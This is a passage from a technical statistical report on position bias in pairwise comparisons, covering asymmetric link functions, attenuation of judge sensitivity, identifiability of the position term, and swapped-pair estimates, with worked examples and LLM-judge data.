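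The estimated size of the effect would depend on which pairs a study included. Pairs with a gap of 1 would give a position term of 0.24, and pairs with a gap of 2 would give 1.40. The order effect peaks at about 10 percentage points near a gap of 1.5, then shrinks because the better item is almost certain to win in either order. The even part of the log-odds keeps growing, so analysts who track percentages could disagree with those who track log-odds about whether the bias is getting better or worse.

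An analyst can measure the even part directly from swapped pairs. In the previous section's calculation for P and Q, half the sum of the two log-odds that P wins now gives g(x), and half the difference gives β(x). A plot of β(x) against the size of g(x) is a flat line for a constant position term and a curve that starts at zero and bends upward for the shifted link. To tell a skewed link from unequal slot weights, the analyst would also need to plot the order effect against the pair's average score.

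Averaging an item's winning probability over the two display orders also gives a symmetric curve for any link, but that curve is not σ(g(x)). *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining LLM judges with human preferences, makes this point for a constant position term, where the log-odds of the averaged probability are an odd function of the gap but not a straight line. With the shifted link and a gap of 2, the averaged probability is 95.2%, which is log-odds of 2.99, while the odd part is 3.72. "The judge's preference with the order effect removed" can therefore mean either the averaged probability or σ(g(x)).

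### Items without a first or second label

Suppose a dataset records only that items i and j were compared and which one won. At a gap of 1, the shifted link gives i an 84.8% chance of beating j. Subtracting in the other order makes the gap −1, and the link then gives j a 22.5% chance of beating i. One of them has to win, but the two chances sum to 107.3%. The model is inconsistent unless the data determine which item's score comes first in the subtraction. If the score of the item shown first always comes first, the two figures describe different display orders and don't have to sum to 100%.

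General theories of pairwise comparison usually leave out display order and, like that of Shah and colleagues, allow only symmetric links. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, allow for ties, rating scales and continuous margins of victory, but require that "i beats j by some margin" and "j beats i by minus that margin" have the same probability. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, drop the assumption that the items have a consistent ranking, but keep the rule that the chances of i beating j and of j beating i sum to 1. They estimate that more than 70% of the triples of players in their StarCraft II data violate the ranking assumption. Yamasaki's method learns the link from the data, but only among symmetric curves.

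Standard software follows the same convention. BradleyTerry2 lets the user replace the logistic curve only with another symmetric one, either the normal curve or one based on the Cauchy distribution. This restriction is sensible for a general-purpose package because the analyst often chooses arbitrarily which item in a row of data is "player 1" and which is "player 2". In the manual's example on citations between statistics journals, *Biometrika* could be either. With an asymmetric link, swapping the two would change the scores.

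Most alternatives that statisticians have proposed change how often upsets happen but not which slot they favour. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) reviews a 2009 model by Abbas and Aslam that uses the Cauchy distribution. This distribution has much heavier tails than the logistic, so when the gap between two items is large, the weaker one has a better chance of winning than under a logistic model, and that chance is the same whichever item is shown first.

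An analyst whose rows always list the first-shown item first could fit a skewed link with a general regression program, since many offer the complementary log-log curve. The intercept of this fit is not the position term β, because an intercept of 0 means that the first of two equal items wins 63% of the time, and an even split corresponds to an intercept of −0.367. Using the curve for "the first item wins" also gives a different model from using it for "the second item wins", because the long tail is on the opposite side. With the logistic curve, the two are the same model with the signs reversed.

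### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

Research on travel choices uses the word "asymmetric" in another sense, which can make evidence for skewed links look stronger than it is. Brathwaite and Walker call a model symmetric if, when a traveller has a 50% chance of choosing an option, equal improvements and deteriorations in that option change the chance by equal amounts. They focus on choices such as driving or cycling to work, where people choose one option much less often than the other.

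By this definition, a logistic curve with a constant β is symmetric because it has the same shape on both sides of its 50% point. It still violates swap symmetry because that point is not at a gap of zero. A response can also be asymmetric in Brathwaite and Walker's sense when display order has no effect. The Bradley–Terry formula π_i/(π_i + π_j) is an example if quality is measured by the strength π instead of the score. Two items with strengths of 2 are evenly matched. Raising one item's strength from 2 to 3 increases its chance to 60%, a gain of 10 points, while lowering it from 2 to 1 reduces its chance to 33%, a loss of 17 points.

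This is also why they can list Weibull and Fréchet noise among the sources of asymmetric models when the same distributions lead to Bradley–Terry. Their own extension of the complementary log-log model works in a similar way. It passes each option's value V through the curve S(V) = log(exp(e^V) − 1) and then subtracts, so that the log-odds are

τ + S(V_1) − S(V_2),

where τ is a constant. If τ is zero, exchanging the options just flips the sign, and calling S(V) the score turns the model back into Bradley–Terry. If τ is not zero, it is an ordinary position term. In neither case does the order effect depend on the gap, as it does when the complementary log-log curve is applied to the gap itself.

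Brathwaite and Walker report that most of their four new asymmetric models fitted travel data much better than the standard logit model, including on held-out data, although the complementary log-log model did not do well. These results are evidence about how people respond to changes in a labelled option, such as a car or a bicycle, and have little bearing on whether a judge favours the first of two answers.

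### Do real judges behave this way?

There is little direct evidence for asymmetric links in pairwise judgments. In 2016 Brathwaite and Walker wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had used the complementary log-log model with variables that differ between the alternatives, which a model of the gap between two scores requires. They said the same of scobit, a skewed relative of the logistic curve that raises σ(x) to a power. *DIAL* gives each LLM judge its own position term, but that term does not vary with the gap between scores. The usual models exclude the shifted link, but it is best regarded as a possibility rather than an established description of any judge.

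There is some indirect evidence that a judge can show no bias on equal items and a clear bias on others. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) asked three LLM judges to compare 500 candidate answers with a reference answer in both orders, on a scale from −2 (a strong win for the second answer) to +2 (a strong win for the first). The paper then splits the average verdicts into a preference for the candidate, which changes sign when the answers swap places, and a preference for the first slot, which doesn't. This is the odd and even split applied to verdicts instead of log-odds. The paper also includes 4,000 comparisons in which both answers were the same text.

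| Judge | First-slot bias, candidate against reference | Ties when both answers are identical |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.33 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | +0.89 | 42.3% |

Nemotron looks like a judge with a constant position term, since its average verdict on identical answers was +0.92, almost the same as its bias on the other pairs. DeepSeek and Qwen do not fit that pattern. They called ties so often on identical answers that their average verdicts there were at most 0.08 and 0.01 from zero, respectively, yet both favored the second slot by a third of a point when the answers differed. Gondara and colleagues take the identical pairs as confirmation of the slot bias. This is true for Nemotron, but a test on identical answers would have missed nearly all of the bias in DeepSeek and Qwen.

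Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found something similar in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, when they tested how citations affect LLM judges. The judges rated identical answers as ties, but display order affected their judgments when one of the answers carried citations.

A skewed link would produce this pattern, but at least two simpler explanations would too. A judge may call a tie because it recognises that the two texts are identical, which isn't evidence of how it would treat two different answers of equal quality. Or the position term may be constant but too small to push an equal pair out of the range that the judge calls a tie, while still changing the verdict on pairs near the edge of that range. To tell these explanations apart, a study would need to make the judge choose between equally good answers with different wording, include pairs with a range of larger gaps in quality,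 and show every pair in both orders.

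## What a symmetric fit does to order-affected data

A symmetric fit has no term for display order, so any order effect in the data affects the scores. If some items come first more often than others, their scores include part of their position advantage. If every pair appears equally often in both orders, no item gains an advantage, but the fit underestimates the gaps between items. Worked examples without a named source are this report's own calculations and assume unlimited data, so they have no sampling error.

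### Unequal time in the first slot

The judge with β = 1 picks the first of two equally good answers, P and Q, 73.1% of the time. If P comes first in 80% of the comparisons, it wins 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 63.9% of them. A symmetric fit has to reproduce this rate, so it puts P above Q by log(0.639/0.361) = 0.57, although the true gap is zero. The table gives the result for other values of f, the share of comparisons in which P comes first.

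| f | P wins | Fitted gap | β(2f − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 54.6% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is an approximation that follows from a general rule for small order effects, Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues. Write ξ* for the true values of the parameters that a fit estimates, ξ† for the values it reaches with unlimited data, and ε for the coefficients of the terms it leaves out. Then

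ξ† − ξ* = H⁻¹Bε + terms of order ε²,

where H = E[w r rᵀ] and B = E[w r zᵀ], and E is an average over all comparisons. For each comparison, r lists how much the log-odds change with each fitted parameter, and z lists the omitted variables. With one judge and no position term, z is just the number 1. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the first-shown item's chance of winning without an order effect.

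This is the formula for a weighted least-squares regression of the omitted effect on the variables in the model. The part of the order effect that correlates with which item came first is added to the scores, and the rest remains as misfit. For P and Q, the only parameter is the gap, and r is +1 when P comes first and −1 when Q does. H is then w and B is w(2f − 1), so the shift is β(2f − 1).

With more items, the rule has a simple form if the items are about equally good and every pair meets equally often. Each item's score shifts by roughly

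β × (times first − times second) / (number of items × comparisons per pair).

In sports leagues where every team meets every other only once, some teams play more home games than others. In a league of 16, a team has either eight home games and seven away games or the reverse. With a home advantage of 0.30, as in the baseball example, and ignoring draws, the extra home game raises a team's fitted score by only about 0.02. In *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments*, Csató, Fűrész and Havran (2026) found that the difficulty of a team's schedule had no significant effect on its points in European football. They conclude that either the unfairness is not serious in practice or the usual way of modelling home advantage in ratings needs re-examining. The first explanation is enough, since an effect this small would be hard to detect.

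The distortion can be much larger if display order is related to quality, even fairly weakly. A judge's sensitivity, γ, is the amount by which the log-odds of choosing the first item rise for each unit of gap x, so the log-odds are γx + β. Liu and colleagues work through an example with a true sensitivity of 1, β = 1, and gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons, a symmetric fit gives a sensitivity of 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.80 if the better response comes first half the time and 1.08 if it comes first 60% of the time.

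Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the estimates converge on the wrong values. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, wordier responses tended to come first, and a model with only scores and sensitivities produced 95% confidence intervals for the win probabilities. These intervals contained the true probability 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and only 36% with 10,000. The simulated judges also favored long responses, and each was biased for or against its own model family, so position was not the only cause of the low coverage.

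*DIAL* isolates the effect of position better. In its simulations, one item of each pair came first 75% of the time, and the fits that ignored order still had substantial error no matter how many LLM judgments they used. With real judges, *DIAL* kept almost all comparisons in one order and swapped only 5%. A fit that pooled all the judges and ignored display order then became markedly worse at predicting held-out human preferences.

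### Balanced order makes gaps look smaller

Suppose instead that every pair appears equally often in both orders. An item with a gap of x over its opponent wins with probability σ(γx + β) when it comes first and σ(γx − β) when it comes second. Its overall win rate is the average,

m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)].

At x = 0 the two terms sum to 1, so m(0) = ½ and equally good items split their wins evenly. This is the benefit of balancing. But the curve is too flat around that point. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), which is the same at β and −β. Since σ(β) = (1 + D)/2, where D is the first-slot preference, this slope equals (1 − D²)/4, and m has a slope of γ(1 − D²)/4 at zero. Converting a probability near ½ to log-odds multiplies small differences by 4, so the log-odds of m have a slope of

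γ(1 − D²).

For pairs of nearly equal quality, a balanced design therefore shrinks the judge's apparent sensitivity to 1 − D² times its true value. Liu and colleagues derive this factor and call the shrinkage attenuation. A judge who picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so the sensitivity estimated by a symmetric fit is only 36% of the true value.

A symmetric fit underestimates sensitivity because it has no order term, so variation caused by order counts as random error, and a judge with more random error looks less responsive to quality. When a coin toss decides the order of two equal items, the toss accounts for a fraction D² of the variance in the verdicts. At any gap between the items, the slope of the log-odds is γ multiplied by 1 minus the share of the variance that comes from order. This slope is always positive and, unless β is zero, below γ. Liu and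 colleagues use this to prove that if the scores are already known, a symmetric fit to balanced data always gives a sensitivity between zero and the true value.

With γ = 1, the log-odds of m(x) simplify to

x − log[(1 + c e^x)/(c + e^x)], where c = cosh β = (e^β + e^(−β))/2.

This is the gap that a symmetric fit would report if it had only this one pair to match. The table lists some values.

| β | D | 1 − D² | True gap of 1 appears as | True gap of 2 appears as | Most that any gap can lose |
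|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.91 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2.31 |

For small gaps the loss is proportional to the gap, but it levels off at log(cosh β) as the gap grows. With β = 2, a gap of 6 would still be fitted as about 4.7. The factor 1 − D² is therefore the worst case and overstates the shrinkage when the items are far apart.

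Statisticians call this behaviour of log-odds non-collapsibility. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment adds 1 to the log-odds of an outcome in each of two patient groups with different baseline risks, but appears to add only 0.79 when the groups are pooled. In pairwise judgments, display order corresponds to the patient group. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that non-collapsibility moves an estimate toward "no effect" but never past it, so for a single pair shown equally often in each order, the better item always stays ahead.

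### What the fit can and cannot detect

In a balanced design, a symmetric fit depends only on these averaged win rates. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, prove this for every symmetric link, whether or not the model is correct. Let p_ij be the probability that i wins when i comes first, and p_ji the probability that j wins when j comes first. Replacing p_ij with

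(p_ij + 1 − p_ji)/2

for every pair leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged, provided that both orders carry equal weight. The proof takes one line. With a symmetric link, a win for i has the same probability in the model in either order, so the log-likelihood can be rearranged until only the averages remain.

The earlier judge preferred P in 82 of 100 comparisons when it came first and in 62 of 100 when it came second. A symmetric fit uses only the total, 144 out of 200, and gives a gap of log(0.72/0.28) = 0.94. It would give the same gap for a judge who preferred P 72% of the time in both orders. That gap is correct for the second judge, but the first judge's gap is 1.00, with a position term of 0.51.

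Liu and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that balance removes the first-order shift, because swapping the items reverses the sign of r but leaves w and z unchanged, which makes the average B zero. The attenuation is second-order. For small β, 1 − D² is about 1 − β²/4, so halving the position term reduces the attenuation to about a quarter. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* reaches a similar result by calculating how much a small change in β would move the scores. In a randomized design, the contributions of the two orders nearly cancel, leaving about βσ″(x) for each pair, where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic curve, plus a chance imbalance that shrinks with more comparisons.

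The balance has to hold for each judge and each pair. It isn't enough for every item to come first in half of its comparisons. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 0 and −2, every pair is compared equally often, and β = 1. The table compares three designs in which each item comes first exactly half the time.

| Display order | Fitted gap between A and B (true gap 2) |
|---|---|
| A before B, B before C, C before A | 2.36 |
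| Every pair in both orders | 1.71 |
| B before A, C before B, A before C | 1.33 |

In the first design, the better item comes first in the two closer matches. Position matters most in close matches, so these two outweigh the lopsided match between A and C, and the fit exaggerates the gaps. In the last design, the reverse happens and the fit understates the gaps.

### Gaps that do not add up

Bradley–Terry scores require gaps to add along a chain, but order-averaged gaps don't. Let A be one unit above B and B one unit above C, with γ = β = 1. In balanced data, A appears to be 0.80 above B, and B appears to be 0.80 above C. These gaps add to 1.60, but the direct comparison of A and C gives 1.67. Averaging over order shrinks every gap, and the shrinkage levels off as gaps grow, so the two one-unit gaps together shrink by more than the single two-unit gap.

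No set of scores can match all three win rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains this kind of limitation by counting parameters. For n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free scores. With three items, two free scores have to reproduce three probabilities, which works only if the gaps add up. *DIAL* proves that if β is not zero and some three items have all met one another, the set of true scores that allow an exact fit has measure zero, so scores drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of falling in it.

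However, the misfit is often too small to notice. In this example, win-matching gives fitted scores of 0.82, 0 and −0.82. These scores give A a 69.4% chance of beating B, compared with an averaged rate of 69.0%, and an 83.8% chance of beating C, compared with an averaged rate of 84.2%. Even with β = 2, the errors are about one percentage point. *DIAL* points out that order averaging can act almost like a change of scale over the range of gaps in a dataset. An analyst who checks a symmetric fit against the averaged win rates could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

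Makur and Singh ran a more informative check on votes from Arena, treating "model i first, model j second" and the reverse as different comparisons. They repeatedly split the votes at random, fitted scores on one half and measured the misfit on the other. The misfit exceeded the test's threshold in about 10% of the splits for small groups of models and about 60% for 21 models, so the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the larger set well. But the test cannot distinguish order effects from other causes of misfit, including inconsistent preferences among three or more models.

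### When the ranking survives

Shrunken gaps matter less if only the ranking is needed. A symmetric fit keeps the true order of the items in a complete, balanced round-robin, where every pair is compared equally often, half the time in each order.

To see why, suppose item i is truly better than item k. The averaged curve m rises with the gap, so i has a higher win rate than k against every third item, and i wins more than half of its meetings with k. Item i therefore has more wins in total. The fitted scores have to reproduce these totals. Since σ also rises with the gap, the same argument shows that the item with the higher fitted score has the higher expected total in the fitted model. So i must also have the higher fitted score.

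The second half of this argument is Butler's result for round robins, and it holds however the data were produced. Yamasaki states it for any strictly increasing link. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the version for reward models, in which a Bradley–Terry fit over all pairs ranks the options by their Borda count, the sum of their win probabilities against the others. The first half requires only that the order-averaged win rate rise with an item's own score and fall with its opponent's. The asymmetric links and unequal slot weights in the previous sections meet this condition, as does a panel of biased judges if every pair gets the same mix of judges.

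The guarantee applies to maximum likelihood. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) studies a different method, which turns the win rates into a random walk among the items and ranks them by how often the walk visits each one. When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, this method can rank two items in the opposite order from their Borda counts.

Even where a symmetric fit would eventually rank the items correctly, it needs more comparisons to do so when the judge is biased. Suppose two items are nearly equal, β = 2, and the analyst counts only total wins. If the presentation order alternates exactly, the analyst needs about 2.4 times as many comparisons as with an unbiased judge. If a coin toss decides each order, the factor is about 5.7, because the tosses add noise to the totals.

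The guarantee can also fail completely, even with unlimited, perfectly balanced data, if some pairs are never compared. Suppose C, E, A and D have scores of 0, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.2 respectively, and the judge has γ = 1 and β = 2. The study compares A with C, C with E, and E with D, but no other pairs.

| Comparison | True gap | Better item wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.0 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
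| E and C | 1.1 | 62.3% | 0.50 |
| D and E | 1.1 | 62.3% | 0.50 |

The fit puts A at 1.05 and D at 1.00, so A ranks first although D is better. D's lead over C is made up of two short steps, each of which loses more than half its length, while A's lead is a single long step. Checking the totals would not reveal the error, because the fit has three free scores and only three win rates to match, and it matches them exactly. If A and D were compared directly, D would win 52% of the time.

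In this design, the fit wrongly ranks A above D unless D's true score exceeds about 2.29. With β = 1 the threshold is about 2.08, so D's actual score of 2.2 would put it first. A reversal therefore requires either a strong order effect or two items with close true scores. Uneven assignment of judges can also cause a reversal, even when the chains are the same length, because a pair judged mostly by a strongly biased judge looks closer than a pair with the same true gap judged by a fair one.

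### A skewed link distorts different gaps

Whether a symmetric fit shrinks or inflates a gap depends on how the order effect varies with the gap. Under the shifted complementary log-log link, the position term is zero for equal items and grows with the gap. A symmetric fit to one pair at a time would then estimate gaps of 1 and 2 as 1.46 and 2.99. With a constant β = 1, it would estimate them as 0.80 and 1.67.

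Most of that enlargement comes from a difference in units. Near zero, one unit of score under the shifted link changes the log-odds by 1.39, so a logistic fit would give larger numbers even without any order effect. A fairer comparison uses the odd part of the log-odds, what remains after subtracting the position term at each gap.

| Order effect | Share of the odd part left near a gap of 0 | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 2 |
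|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 1 | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| Shifted complementary log-log link | 100% | 99% | 80% |

Both kinds of order effect shrink the gaps on this scale, but a constant position term causes the largest proportional shrinkage for close pairs, and the skewed link causes it for distant pairs. Dividing every gap in the second judge's data by a constant 1 − D² would not correct the shrinkage, because D is zero and the gaps would stay the same.

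### Attenuation in real LLM judges

Among eight LLM judges with published sensitivities, those that favored one slot more strongly tended to have lower sensitivities, as they would under attenuation. Liu and colleagues compared the sensitivities, which came from a model without a position term, with how unevenly each judge divided its choices between the two slots, and found a rank correlation of −0.98. Kimi-k2-thinking-turbo had a sensitivity of 3.51 and an imbalance of 0.08, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a sensitivity of 0.05 and an imbalance of 0.98. This alone does not establish attenuation, because weaker judges might both respond less to quality and rely more on position.

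Liu and colleagues therefore tested the factor 1 − D² on questions they had not used to estimate the position terms. The dataset has 18 judges and 990 questions, one for each pair of 45 language models. They used 594 questions for calibration, estimating each judge's β from swapped pairs and then the models' scores. On another 198 questions, they kept the scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, once without a position term and once with β at its calibrated value. If the theory is right, the first sensitivity divided by the second should be close to 1 − D².

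Fifteen of the 18 judges gave usable ratios. The correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99. On average, the observed ratio was 1.03 times the predicted one (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08). Fourteen of the 15 sensitivities rose when the model included position, but only six increases were clearly distinguishable from zero. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | D | Sensitivity without β | Sensitivity with β | Observed ratio | 1 − D² |
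|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Llama-4-Scout favors the second slot, but its sensitivity still nearly doubles because the attenuation depends on the size of D, not its sign. The two most biased judges lose somewhat less sensitivity than 1 − D² predicts, which is expected if some of the gaps are large.

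The correlation of 0.99 confirms that the small-gap formula is accurate enough for this dataset, but it is weak evidence that the judges really have constant position terms. Only gemma-3n-E4B and Llama-4-Scout show strong attenuation, and the other 13 ratios all lie between about 0.85 and 1.01. More importantly, the calibrated β enters both the prediction and the second sensitivity. With small gaps and balanced orders, fitting the same verdicts with and without a fixed β gives a ratio close to 1 − D² almost regardless of the verdicts. There is better evidence for some kind of position term, since adding one reduced the prediction error on unseen questions by 14 to 23% across four datasets.

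The three judges without usable ratios had the strongest first-slot preferences, all above 0.90. The formula predicts that a symmetric fit would give less than a fifth of their true sensitivity. But even with the position term, the estimated sensitivity was zero for two of them and only 0.11 for the third. When a judge chooses the first response almost every time, very few of its verdicts can be used to estimate how much it responds to quality.

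## Whether the data can separate position from quality

A position term corrects the scores only if the data can determine its size, which depends on which items were compared and in which order. If the design does not separate position from quality, collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate them either.

### A baseline that always comes first

A common way to test new models is to compare each one with the same baseline model, whose answer always appears in slot A. If the baseline's score is s_0 and a challenger's score is s_i, the log-odds that the baseline wins are

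s_0 − s_i + β.

Adding any number c to both β and every challenger's score leaves every prediction unchanged, because s_0 − (s_i + c) + (β + c) = s_0 − s_i + β.

Suppose the baseline beats challenger 1 in 69% of comparisons and challenger 2 in 55%, which gives log-odds of 0.8 and 0.2. Each row below reproduces these results exactly, with the baseline's score set to zero.

| β | Challenger 1 | Challenger 2 |
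|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Challenger 2 is 0.6 above challenger 1 in every row, so the design can rank the challengers. But both are worse than the baseline if β is 0 and better than it if β is 1, and people usually run the test to find out whether a new model beats the baseline.

A fitting program may still report a single value for β. Many programs add a small penalty on large parameter values, and Liu and colleagues point out that when different parameter values give identical predictions, the penalty alone determines which values the program reports.

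The choice of order can reverse the conclusion. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, had an LLM judge compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. A study that always put the human version first would have found people slightly ahead. If there were no ties, and if we treat the quality gap as the same for every pair, the two rates give β = 0.80 and put the human versions 0.57 behind the AI versions.

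Gondara and colleagues faced the same problem with their fixed reference answer. When the candidate always came first, they could observe only the sum of the preference for the candidate and the slot bias, so they needed the reverse-order pass to separate the two.

### The cycle criterion

*DIAL* gives an exact test for whether a design can determine both the scores and β. The test uses a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a link between two points. Every item must be reachable from every other item through a chain of comparisons, and the graph must contain a loop whose order signs have a nonzero sum. As you go around the loop, a comparison's sign is +1 if the item you leave came first and −1 if it came second.

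The test works because score gaps cancel around a loop. At each step, the log-odds that the item you leave beats the next one equal the gap between their scores plus or minus β. Adding the log-odds around the whole loop therefore gives β times the sum of the signs. If the signs don't sum to zero, dividing by their sum gives β.

If every loop sums to zero, each item can have a level such that the first-shown item in every comparison is exactly one level above the second. Raising each item's score by c times its level and lowering β by c then changes no prediction. In the baseline design, the baseline is at level 1 and all the challengers are at level 0.

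| Design | Sum of signs | Do the data determine β? |
|---|---|---|
| P before Q, Q before P | 2 | Yes |
| A before B, B before C, A before C | 1 | Yes |
| A before C, A before D, B before C, B before D | 0 | No |

In the design with P and Q, the loop goes from P to Q through the comparison where P came first, then back to P through the one where Q came first. Half the sum of the log-odds around this loop is β, which is the earlier calculation in another form.

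With three items, position can be separated from quality even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A beats B 81.8% of the time, B beats C 81.8% of the time and A beats C 92.4% of the time, with the winner shown first in each case. The log-odds are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Without an order effect, the third would equal the sum of the first two, 3.0. The shortfall of 0.5 is β. Any loop of three comparisons is enough to estimate β, whichever item of each pair comes first. The quality differences cancel around the loop, leaving β multiplied by the sum of three numbers that are each +1 or −1, and that sum cannot be zero.

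The four-item design fails because A and B always come first. Its only loop runs from A to C, B, D and back to A, with signs +1, −1, +1 and −1, which sum to zero. Comparing A with B, in either order, would fix this by creating a loop of three. Reversing the order of any one pair would also work. A ladder design, in which each new model is compared only with the previous one, has no loops, so it cannot determine β.

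If the regression has one row per comparison, with the first-shown item listed first, a rank check tests whether the data can separate position from quality. The item columns and the intercept together must have a rank equal to the number of items. When they don't, many regression programs drop a column, which an analyst can easily overlook.

Outside information can also make up for a design that fails to separate position from quality. *DIAL* shows that a judge needs fewer comparisons of its own if other judges have already established how the items differ. For example, if a challenger is known to be exactly as good as the baseline, the baseline's log-odds against it are β. This only works if the judge judges quality the way the others do.

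### Why swapped pairs are safer than longer loops

A loop of three or more items gives the right β only if gaps add up. Suppose a study shows A before B, B before C and C before A, and the first-shown item wins 62% of the time in all three pairs. The items could be equally good and the judge could have a position term of 0.5, or the judge could have no order effect and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits log-odds into a part that comes from score differences and a part that circulates around loops. When each pair is shown in only one order, an order effect can look exactly like the circulating part. Also showing B before A would distinguish the two explanations, because B would win 62% of the time under the order effect and 38% under the circular preference.

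The wrong link function can cause a similar problem by producing a false order effect. Suppose a judge follows the Thurstone model with no order effect, and A, B and C are one unit apart on its scale, with A the best. A beats B and B beats C 84.1% of the time, and A beats C 97.7% of the time. If the better item always came first, a logistic analysis would give log-odds of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, and therefore β = −0.42, which wrongly indicates a preference for the second slot. If each pair is shown in both orders, the analysis gives β = 0 for any judge with a symmetric link and no order effect, because the log-odds of choosing the first item are equal and opposite in the two orders.

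A design can also pass the test and still estimate β imprecisely. With 1,000 comparisons of two nearly equal items and a weak order effect, an even split between the orders gives a 95% interval for β of about ±0.12. If only 5% of the comparisons are swapped, the interval widens to about ±0.28. *DIAL* found that its order-aware fits remained stable on three benchmarks with only 5% swapped, but those fits used many thousands of judgments.

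### Estimating β from pairs that flip

Swapped pairs also give a simple estimate of β that requires no scores. Suppose a judge sees P and Q once in each order, and P is better by x. The odds that the judge picks the first-shown answer are e^(x+β) when P comes first and e^(−x+β) when Q does.

If the two verdicts are independent, the probability of picking the first slot both times is the product of two probabilities, and so is the probability of picking the second slot both times. Dividing one product by the other gives

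(odds of "always first" to "always second") = e^(x+β) × e^(−x+β) = e^(2β).

The gap has cancelled, so an analyst can pool pairs of very different difficulty. If a judge picks the first slot both times in 90 pairs and the second slot both times in 10, then e^(2β) is 9, β is ½ log 9 = 1.10, and D is 0.5. The 95% interval for β runs from about 0.77 to 1.43. (The difference between the counts, 80 out of 100, is not D, because the 100 pairs leave out all those in which the judge chose the same answer twice.)

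The table shows what this judge would do with pairs of different sizes of gap.

| Gap | Always first | Always second | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 46.7% | 5.2% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 3.1% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.2% |

The ratio of the first two columns is 9 to 1 in every row (apart from rounding), but the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap rises from 37.5% to 94.2%. This share, often called position consistency, therefore depends on how hard the pairs are as well as on the judge, so two studies of the same judge can agree on β and still report very different consistency.

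Liu and colleagues use a general version, conditional logistic regression, which also handles repeated judgments of a pair. Groups of judgments in which the same response wins every time drop out, because they carry no information about β once the total is fixed. This left 2,635 of their 4,201 calibration groups. If all the remaining pairs show a preference for the same slot, the estimate becomes infinite, so they apply a standard correction to keep it finite. For simple swapped pairs, the correction amounts to adding half a pair to each count, so 100 pairs against 0 would give β = 2.65. Two of the judges, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, produced such data. Both judges' D of 0.94 shows a very strong preference for the first slot, but its exact value depends partly on the correction and the number of pairs.

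β can still be estimated when the judge is allowed to declare ties. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *BayesJudge* that the tie parameter cancels from the odds of a win against a loss, so the e^(2β) rule still holds among pairs where neither verdict is a tie. Their position parameter is half the β used here. Pairs with one tie can also be used to estimate β, because if an answer wins once and ties once, the odds that the win came from the first slot are e^β.

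Swapping the order of two answers cancels the quality gap between those particular answers, whereas a leaderboard gives each model a single score for all prompts. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but on each prompt one of them is ahead by 2, each as often as the other. A judge with β = 1 then picks the first-shown answer 61% of the time, and a fit with one score per model gives β = 0.45, while swapped pairs give β = 1. Both estimates are correct for their own statistical model, so using a β from swapped pairs in a leaderboard fit, as Liu and colleagues do in their held-out test, can over-correct if the better model changes a lot from prompt to prompt.

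### Judges that hardly vary

The swapped-pair estimate assumes that, for a given pair, the verdict in one order is independent of the verdict in the other. This is hard to defend for an LLM judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. In the extreme case, the judge picks the first-shown answer whenever the quality gap in its favour plus β is above zero. If β is positive, the judge picks the first slot both times when the two answers are within β of each other, and otherwise picks the better answer both times. It never picks the second slot both times, so the estimate is infinite whether β is 0.1 or 3. Only the share of pairs where the chosen answer changes with the order carries information about the size of β, and the estimate discards that share.

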